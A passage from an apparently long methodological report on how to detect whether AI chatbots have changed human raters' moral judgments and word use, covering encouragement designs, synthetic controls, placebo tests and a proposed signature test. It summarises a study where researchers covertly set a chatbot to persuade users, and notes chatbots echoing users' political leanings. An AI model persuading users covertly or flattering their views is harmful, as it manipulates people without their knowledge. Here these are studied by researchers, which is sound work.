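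*Beyond Code* (2025) examines software developers during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. It points out that some Italians could get around the ban with software that disguised their location. Counting them as people without ChatGPT makes the ban's estimated effect too small. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses a staggered release, in which Change.org gave the United States, Britain and Canada full access to its AI tool eleven weeks before Australia. It studies petitions rather than attitudes, but a rating company could introduce a tool to its teams on different dates and compare their judgments in the same way.

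Researchers can use a ban to study opinion, at least as people express it online. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) studied Twitter users who had engaged with the Russian outlets Russia Today and Sputnik before both were banned. From the sixth day on, the ban no longer had a detectable effect on the slant of their posts. Bans can also change who is left to study. After Reddit removed many communities at once, 15.6% of the users in *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) became inactive.

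*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using AI's arrival to study attitudes. The researchers analyzed millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users became more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning users became more conservative. The researchers tested other possible causes, such as the 2022 midterm elections, but these did not explain the change.

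Most of the change came from less active users, whose comments also began to look more AI-written. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to. The commenters' opinions may therefore have stayed the same while a chatbot supplied stronger wording. Raters' labels can change in a similar way when they delegate their work to AI.

An outage could help separate delegation from persuasion. A few hours without a chatbot are unlikely to undo months of influence, but they prevent raters from copying its answers. If labels moved back toward the raters' older answers during the outage and away again when the service returned, some raters had probably been delegating. Unchanged labels would be harder to interpret, because raters could have switched to another chatbot. The developer would also need to check whether the heaviest users had stopped working until their chatbot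 came back.

### How low-exposure panels decay

A low-exposure panel becomes less useful as AI spreads. Suppose AI has shifted heavy users' ratings by 10 points, and an ideal comparison group's ratings would not have shifted at all.

Some light users will become regular users. Among the non-users in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 5% thought it highly likely that they would use a chatbot within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If all of these 21% start and move by the full 10 points, the light group's average moves by 2.1 points and the estimated effect falls to 7.9. If 21% of the remaining non-users start each year, fewer than half of the original group are still non-users after three years, and the estimate falls to 4.9.

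Removing people from the light group because they start using AI can bias the estimate upward. Suppose both groups' average ratings would have risen by 2 points without AI, and AI raises the heavy group's average by another 10. In the light group, the whole rise comes from the fifth of members who are reconsidering their views. Their ratings rise by 10 points, and they are also the people who start using chatbots. Removing them leaves a light group with no change, while the heavy group has risen by 12 points, so the estimate is 12 instead of 10. It is better to keep everyone in their original group, record how much AI they use, and account for the smaller difference in exposure.

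Other light users will encounter AI without knowing it, in search summaries, news articles or messages from colleagues. If this moves them 2 points in the same direction as the heavy users, the estimate falls from 10 to 8. Users who conceal their AI use also lower the estimate, because the developer will count some of them as light users. This is a risk with raters, since none of the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples admitted using it.

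Light users can also absorb views from the people around them. If friends who use chatbots shift light users' judgments by 3 points, the estimated effect of AI exposure falls from 10 points to 7.

Hidden exposure and borrowed views usually make the estimate too small, so finding little difference between heavy and light users is weak evidence that AI has had no influence. A backlash can make the estimate too large, if light users dislike AI and move away from opinions they associate with it. If they moved 2 points in the opposite direction from heavy users, the estimated effect on heavy users would be 12 points, 2 more than the true effect.

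### Offering or withholding AI at random

As with the rater panel, random assignment can keep people's reasons for choosing to use AI from biasing the comparison. A developer can randomly choose who gets free access to a chatbot first, or pay a randomly chosen group to stop using AI.

People don't always use AI when offered it or avoid it when asked to. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), allowing randomly chosen students to use AI raised the share who did by about 66 percentage points, according to account records. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer service workers at Alibaba used their AI assistant's suggestions in some chats and not others, so the researchers estimated the effect of having access separately from the effect of using it.

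Offering AI to non-users can show whether starting to use it changes people's judgments, while withholding it from regular users shows whether their judgments depend on continued use. Someone persuaded by a chatbot last year may still hold the same view after two weeks without it, so finding no difference after withholding AI wouldn't mean that it had never influenced the users.

Some researchers are already trying to withhold AI access. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* invites volunteers to go through about two weeks of normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block and normal use again. The study measures thinking, productivity and stress, among other things, but not moral judgment. A research proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, outlines a six-month experiment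 on political attitudes. One group would get a chatbot with ordinary settings, another would get one instructed to present several perspectives, and a third would get none. As the proposal notes, people in the third group might use other AI tools on their own.

### From an offer to the effect of use

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly encourage some people to do something, without forcing them. Suppose a developer randomly offers half of its raters a free chatbot. 60% of raters with the offer use AI, compared with 30% of those without it, and approval of some act is 3 points higher in the group with the offer.

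| Type of rater | Share of raters | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI anyway | 30% | Uses AI | Uses AI |
| Persuaded by the offer | 30% | Doesn't use AI | Uses AI |
| Refuses either way | 40% | Doesn't use AI | Doesn't use AI |

The offer changes the behavior of only the middle type. If it affects judgments only by changing who uses AI, these 30% of raters must account for the entire 3-point difference. Their approval must therefore have risen by

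$$\frac{3\text{ points}}{0.60-0.30}=10\text{ points}.$$

Besides random assignment, this calculation needs several assumptions. One, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction, is that the offer affects judgments only by changing whether people use AI. If the free chatbot came with a training session that raised everyone's approval by 0.6 points, only 2.4 of the 3 points would come from AI use, and the true effect would be 8 points. The error would be the same if the offer led the 30% who used AI anyway to use it more, and this raised their approval by 2 points.

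The offer must also not drive anyone away from AI, an assumption called monotonicity. This assumption would fail if, for example, a rater stopped using chatbots because they suspected the developer of monitoring the free account. Finally, raters with the offer must not influence those without it, for example by discussing their chatbot conversations with them.

Even if all this holds, the 10 points apply only to raters whose chatbot use changed because of the offer. Heavy users who need no encouragement might be more easily influenced, or chatbots might already have changed their views as much as they ever will. People who refuse even a free chatbot might react differently from both groups.

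Dividing by a small difference in uptake also magnifies errors. In Blank and colleagues' browsing data, households one standard deviation higher in predicted usefulness were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. If researchers used the same instrument to study moral judgments, and something other than ChatGPT use shifted these households' approval by 0.1 points, dividing by 0.025 would turn that shift into a false effect of 4 points.

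If 15% of answers flip by chance, the developer would need about 2,600 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference on one yes-or-no question. Even then, the margin of error on the 10-point effect would be about 7 points. Averaging ten questions, with the same correlation as before, would reduce the number of raters needed to about 730 per group. The proposed experiment on political attitudes would have 600 to 900 people in total, split into three groups, so it could easily miss an effect this small if its measures were similarly noisy.

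### Eight weeks of real use

A recent field experiment shows that the answer can be very different when people use AI for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some of them a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version.

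Eight weeks later, the persuasive version had moved people by only 0.034 standard deviations. Assignment to it had raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those whose exposure changed, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.14. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved people by 0.36 standard deviations.

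This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Brief mentions also seemed to persuade less than a full conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings to raise the subject received more than twice as many of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

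Predictions for raters based on the short persuasion experiments could therefore be far too high. But raters who compare answers to moral questions encounter moral arguments all day, so infrequent exposure would do less to limit the effect on them. The study also can't estimate the effect of using AI compared with not using it, because everyone in it used a chatbot. Views on an economic policy may also respond differently from moral judgments.

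### Assigned use and chosen use

Random assignment protects only the comparison that the researchers randomized. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. But participants could talk for longer, and they averaged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day.

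People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they had been at the start. But at the same level of use, people assigned to voice chatbots ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, although this advantage faded among heavy users. The first result might have led one to expect voice chatbots to make people lonelier, since the voice groups talked for longer.

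One possible reason for the contrast is that people whose month was going badly used the chatbot more, as the rater with doubts about divorce might. Comparing heavy and light users still has this problem, even if everyone was randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues adjusted the voice results for time spent with the chatbot, which the type of chatbot had influenced, so these results do not cleanly compare the randomly assigned groups. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly in all conditions, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused this.

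A trial with raters should therefore compare everyone offered AI with everyone not offered it, however much they use it, and treat the amount of use as a separate question. Randomizing whole teams would help account for raters influencing one another. Suppose the developer offers a chatbot to half the members of some teams and to nobody in others. Approval is 55% among raters with the offer, 52% among their teammates without it, and 50% in the teams where nobody had it. The offer directly raised approval by 3 points among raters who received it, and indirectly raised it by 2 points among their teammates. But raters in the teams without the offer would still live among people who use AI, so the experiment would miss any influence that had already reached everyone.

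## Traces of AI influence in large populations

If AI has already influenced nearly everyone, a developer has no unexposed people to compare raters with. The developer can instead check whether people have become more like language models. Models differ from people in specific ways, and if a population has changed mostly in those ways since ChatGPT's release, AI is a more likely cause than if it had changed in other ways. Researchers have mainly looked for such changes in word use, because chatbots overuse certain words and large archives show how often people used them over time.

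### Scoring the words ChatGPT favors

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them. The 2026 version uses 824,634 English-language podcast episodes published from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept only conversations between at least two people and trained a classifier to remove episodes that sounded scripted. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted talk probably remains.

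To find out which words ChatGPT favors, they asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after the editing. If a share $p_{\text{human}}$ of the originals and a share $p_{\text{GPT}}$ of the edited versions contain the word, its GPT score is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}.$$

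For example, if a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds rise 11-fold, from 1/99 to 1/9, and its score is $\ln 11\approx 2.4$. A word that the models use as often as people do scores zero. The final score combines results from three models, three instructions and three sources of abstracts. "Delve" scored at or near the top. In one set of abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the word's odds by about 380.

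### "Delve" and its synthetic control

The use of "delve" might have changed even without ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues needed to estimate how it would have changed. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unexposed units that tracks the exposed unit before the event. Here the units are words. For each word that ChatGPT favors, they built the mix in four steps.

1. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning. Someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less, so ChatGPT would have affected "explore" too.
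2. They kept the half of the remaining vocabulary with GPT scores nearest zero.
3. From these they picked the 100 "donor" words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT.
4. They gave the donors weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that made the mix match the favored word as closely as possible over those six years.

The same mix then continues past the release date as the estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Suppose the mix is 60% one word and 40% another, and before the release all three words appear in 100 of every 10,000 episodes. Later the first donor appears in 110 and the second in 95. The synthetic control is then $0.6\times110+0.4\times95=104$. If "delve" now appears in 150 episodes, it is 44% above its counterfactual. (The researchers worked with logarithms of the frequencies, but the idea is the same.)

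In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release was about 44% above its synthetic control, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. It was 32% above in education podcasts and 31% above in business podcasts, though the evidence for these was weaker. The rise was 9% in a sample from all subjects, and use fell by 7% in sports podcasts.

Treating the gap as ChatGPT's effect requires three assumptions. Speakers must not have reacted to the release before it happened, which is easy to accept. The mix of donor words must have closely tracked the target word for a long time before the release, which the researchers could check. ChatGPT must also not have affected how often people used the donor words, which nobody can fully verify. If it also increased their use, the estimate is too small.

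### Placebo words and placebo dates

A synthetic control can diverge from its target by chance. To see how often this happens, Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had favored it, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the gap between the word and its control before and after ChatGPT's release. "Delve" diverged from its control more than any of the donor words did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

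The result for a single word could reflect a lucky choice of word, so the researchers extended the analysis to 3,535 words. Of the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls and 8 became less common. Counting only clear changes, 13 rose and 2 fell. The effect weakened steadily as they included words with lower scores, and it mostly disappeared when they shuffled the scores among the words. However, words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer.

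The study also repeated the analysis with 28 placebo launch dates, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT appeared. Growth in the use of the 36 top words did not speed up after these dates. After the actual launch, their use relative to the controls grew about 8% a year faster than before. The acceleration was largest when the break was set at September 2023, ten months after the launch. Gradual adoption of ChatGPT would produce that delay, but so would another influence that arrived in 2023 and favored the same words. The match with ChatGPT's own vocabulary makes such a coincidence unlikely.

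Tests like these can overturn an earlier result. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT's release while progressive users did not. The original similarity measure gave higher scores to longer comments, and conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until about the time ChatGPT appeared. When Liu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, the similarity scores still tracked the original ones almost perfectly.

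With length held fixed, the difference between the two groups disappeared. Liu then tested more than two thousand dates as the turning point, and ChatGPT's release ranked only at the 60th percentile. The first version of the paper reported the effect even though a similar test had put the release date in the middle of the ranking. The one change that remained in the reanalysis was that comments from left and right grew more similar between 2019 and 2022, which was too early for ChatGPT to be the cause.

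### The reversal, and a game with synonyms

Use of "delve" rose relative to its synthetic control until around the middle of 2024, then declined. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample from all subjects. These later figures are less certain because they assume that a control matched on pre-2022 data is still valid more than three years later. But a developer who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise.

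Yakura and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall in the use of "delve". People had learned to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing and may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, and GPT-5 removed it from abstracts more often than it added it. Other words that early models used unusually often, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

Podcasts can't show whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's speech, so the researchers tested this in an experiment with 496 people. Participants looked at six pictures and picked the one a chatbot was describing. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym.

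Participants then did three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles before moving on to new pictures without the chatbot. The figures were now 58% and 23%. Only 15 of the 496 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence word choice without people realizing, at least for a few minutes. The experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts for months. People may also resist changes to their views on euthanasia more than changes to their word choice, since few have a reason to resist "mug".

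### A study without a counterfactual

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reached a more cautious conclusion from similar material. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, taking equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. Overall, 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI became about 23% more common, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change.

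Individual words changed less consistently. Fourteen of the 20 became more common, five of them significantly, but "realm" and "crucial", which chatbots are also known for, became significantly rarer. "Align" became more common, perhaps because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate from the much larger study, but the change was not statistically significant. The reported rates imply only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 afterward.

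Anderson and colleagues followed the same podcasts over time, so new shows with wordier hosts can't explain their result. The mix of speech still changed somewhat, since Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones. Their use of synonyms as a baseline is also debatable. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", the fall in "explore" would exaggerate the difference between the two words, which is why Yakura and colleagues excluded close synonyms.

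The bigger limitation is that Anderson and colleagues compared two periods but did not estimate what would have happened without AI. They acknowledge this and note that many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Chatbots may have picked up a trend from people and amplified it. They write that researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI text each one encounters to settle the question. That is essentially the same design as the rater panel described earlier, except that it would track word use instead of moral judgments.

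The placebo dates count against a steady earlier trend as the full explanation, because use of the favored words accelerated only after ChatGPT arrived. They don't rule out that chatbots amplified a change already under way, but in that case chatbots would still have caused the acceleration.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-favored words also became more common in news writing, while matched baseline words did not. Journalists may have used chatbots to write some of that text, so the increase is weak evidence that anyone's own vocabulary has changed. But it suggests that people who never use chatbots still encounter AI's phrasing in the news.

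### Moral and political topics in chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for something closer to moral opinion in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a website. Their model of a feedback loop, in which people and an AI keep counting each other's opinions as fresh evidence, predicts that views will converge. They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people, who consulted an AI "authority" that summarized their opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions bunched near one extreme. Real people may defer less than language models playing people do, so the researchers checked the chat logs for falling diversity.

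They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation and arranged the 5.4 million results in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the tree has $T$ concepts and that branch has $B$, diversity is

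$$1-\frac{\log\big(\text{average of } T/B\big)}{\log T}.$$

When pairs have nothing in common, their smallest shared branch is the whole tree and diversity is 1. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair's smallest shared branch has a thousand, diversity is 0.5.

The website switched to newer versions of the models on known dates. If newer versions had learned from more recent human data, the loop would tighten with each switch. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend. In its simplest form,

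$$D_t=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-t_0)+e_t,$$

where $D_t$ is diversity on day $t$ and $t_0$ is the day of the switch. The slope is $b$ before the switch and $b+c$ after it, so a negative $c$ means that the trend turned downward. The design assumes that other influences, such as the spread of ChatGPT through schools, change smoothly and would not bend the line on that particular day.

The trend in the main measure bent downward at all three switches the researchers could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Over the whole period, however, the diversity of moral and political topics fell in people's messages to GPT-4 and rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. The rise is compatible with the downward bends, which may only have slowed it. But if a feedback loop were the strongest influence, diversity should have fallen for both models.

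### Who was using the site

A bend could also be a composition effect, caused by a change in who is using the AI. Suppose students ask about a wide range of moral questions for their essays, while everyone else mostly returns to a few favorite subjects. If students start leaving in the week of a switch, diversity will start to fall even though nobody's interests have narrowed. They might leave because the school term ended that week. The switch itself could also drive some users away, for example if the new version is worse at essays. This is a bigger problem for the design, because the departures would start on the day of the switch and checking that other events changed smoothly would not catch them.

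Turnover among a forum's users can be large. In one of the Reddit forums Liu studied, people who first posted after ChatGPT's release wrote 73% of the later comments, and these newcomers wrote slightly more alike than established users did.

Qiu and colleagues tried to account for turnover by comparing heavy users with themselves over time. They tested whether a person's topics became less diverse as the number of past version switches grew, adjusting for the date, message length and several other factors. All six versions of the test gave negative estimates, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The main measure, based on 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. That correction is harsh because the tests use overlapping data, but the result is still suggestive at best. The researchers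 call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell.

Even a solid finding of this kind would not show what the newer version did differently. It might have given answers that prompted fewer follow-up questions, or refused more often to discuss politics. Either change would make people's messages less varied without changing what they believed.

Chat messages are a poor guide to what people believe. Someone who asks for an essay against the death penalty may support it, and someone who asks ten questions about divorce may be a lawyer. A change in the diversity of messages also doesn't show which way opinions moved. If everyone on the site began asking about abortion after a court ruling, measured diversity would fall, but opinions on abortion might spread further apart. Podcast vocabulary doesn't reveal moral views either, because a speaker can pick up "meticulous"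 from a chatbot without adopting its ethics. A developer has to examine raters' moral judgments directly to learn whether they have moved toward AI's.

### A signature test for moral judgments

The word study's logic could also apply to moral judgments, though nobody appears to have tried it on raters. If AI has influenced raters, their judgments should have changed most on the questions where the model's answers differed most from those people gave before they used it.

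For each anchor item, the developer needs an average human answer from before chatbots, for instance from one of the older datasets. Subtracting it from the model's answer gives the gap, $g_i$. The shift, $s_i$, is the raters' average answer today minus the old one. The developer then fits

$$s_i=a+k\,g_i+e_i,$$

where $k$ is the share of the gap that raters have closed. The table gives an invented example, with ratings of how wrong an act is from 1 to 9.

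| Act | People before chatbots | Model | Gap | Raters in 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Keeping a lost umbrella | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Skipping a friend's wedding | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

The raters have moved a fifth of the way toward the model on each item, so $k$ is 0.2. A change that affects every item equally doesn't alter $k$. If new instructions had made raters 0.3 points stricter about everything, the shifts would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and $k$ would still be 0.2. For the same reason, the test would miss AI influence that made raters stricter about everything by the same amount.

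Three items are far too few, because three unrelated shifts would fall in the same order as the gaps one time in six. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point, and shifts unrelated to AI have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 items, the standard error of $k$ is about 0.11, and the developer could easily miss a true value of 0.2. With 100 items, the standard error falls to 0.05. The developer can also use the shuffling test from the podcast study, randomly reassigning the gaps to items thousands of times and checking how often the shuffled $k$ is as large as the real one.

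Some gaps between people's and AI models' moral ratings are large enough to help detect AI influence. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compared people's ratings of short scenarios with those of GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right). People gave −2.3 to breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information, and the model gave −3.9. People gave 2.4 to turning down a well-paid job with a weapons maker on principle, and the model gave 3.9. If raters absorbed the model's tendency toward more extreme ratings, they would rate bad acts lower and good acts higher, which the test would detect even if their overall average stayed the same.

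Schröder and colleagues also altered the scenarios slightly. People disapproved of closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor but mildly approved of closing it on an elderly mosquito, rating that act 1.2, while the model still rated it −3.3. A rater who condemns shutting out a mosquito has more likely copied a model's answer than come to agree with it, so items like this could help detect delegation, though newer models may not make the same mistake.

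### Running the test on earlier years

People may have been moving in the model's direction before they had chatbots. To check, the developer can run the test on two sets of answers from before 2022. Suppose people rated the same three acts in 2016 and 2021, and the shifts between those years were 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Opinion would already have been closing the gaps at a rate of 0.15 every five years. If that trend continued from 2021 to 2026, it would account for 0.15 of the 0.2, leaving 0.05 for AI or anything else new.

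Regression to the mean can make raters seem to converge on the model even when they haven't. If the 2021 average for an item happened to be too low, both the shift from 2021 to 2026 and the initial gap between raters and the model look too large. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes the same error in trials of blood pressure drugs, which seemed to work best in the patients with the highest initial readings.

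The size of the error depends on how many people answered. Suppose five people rated each item in 2021, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1. The error in each old average has a variance of $2^2/5=0.8$. If nobody's opinion has changed at all, the expected value of $k$ is

$$\frac{0.8}{1+0.8}\approx 0.44,$$

more than twice the effect in the example. With 50 people per item it would be about 0.07.

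The placebo makes the problem worse because the same error works in the opposite direction there. A 2021 average that is too low makes the rise from 2016 to 2021 look too small, so with five people per item the expected placebo result is −0.44. Because of noise alone, people would appear to move away from the model before ChatGPT and toward it afterward, which would look to a developer like excellent evidence of AI influence.

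To fix this, researchers can split the 2021 raters at random and calculate the gaps from one half and the shifts from the other. The chance errors in the gaps are then unrelated to those in the shifts, so they no longer create a false effect, although errors in the gaps still pull $k$ toward zero. The split requires a dataset that kept individual answers.

### When models and people move together

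A harder problem is that models learned their moral judgments from people, including raters. Suppose 50% of people accepted some act in 2021, 54% did in 2024, and 56% do in 2026, all without any influence from AI. Acceptance of a second act stayed at 50% throughout. A model trained on answers from 2024 gives 54% and 50%. The gaps between the model's answers and people's 2021 answers are then 4 points and 0, and the shifts in people's answers from 2021 to 2026 are 6 points and 0. The test would wrongly indicate that raters moved toward the model, when the model's answers only reflected a change already under way. The placebo would reveal this only if acceptance of the first act was already rising before 2022.

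Comparing users of different chatbots would help separate AI influence from broader trends. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models judged 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit. Before debating, GPT-4.1 decided that the person telling the story was not at fault in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If raters who use GPT-4.1 have become more forgiving in cases where only that model finds the storyteller not at fault, and raters who use Claude have not, a trend that affects everyone can't explain the difference. Here too, the developer should assign the chatbots at random.

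The developer also needs the signature of the model that raters were using at the time. ChatGPT's preference for "delve" went from extreme to slightly negative within a few versions, and *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that AI-favored words in scientific papers become more or less common as models change. Models' moral answers may change as quickly. A developer who compares the answers of 2023 raters with those of a 2026 model could find no match even if the 2023 model influenced the raters strongly. Companies retire old models, so it is worth recording each version's answers to the anchor items while that version is available.

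A model's answer to an anchor item may also differ from the answer it gives a particular user. The AI-assisted Reddit comments that Wang and colleagues studied leaned toward the politics of the post they answered, whether liberal or conservative. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would make strict raters stricter and lenient raters more lenient, rather than moving them all toward one position. The developer could check whether raters have moved further in the direction they already leaned, again using separate early answers to establish the lean.

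AI can influence people without taking a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to promote any value or recommend an action. Their stated priorities still shifted temporarily toward personal concerns. The signature test would miss such an effect because a model that declines to take sides gives no clear answer to subtract. It would also miss AI keeping judgments from changing, because raters who stayed near their old answers on items where the model agreed with them would show no gap from the model's answers and no shift.

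Finally, some raters may deliberately move away from AI, as speakers perhaps did with "delve". If 60% of raters close 20% of the gap and the other 40% widen it by 30%, the movements cancel and $k$ is zero, even though AI has affected every rater. Estimating $k$ separately for raters who like and dislike AI could reveal both movements. The developer should ask about those attitudes early, before experience with chatbots changes them.
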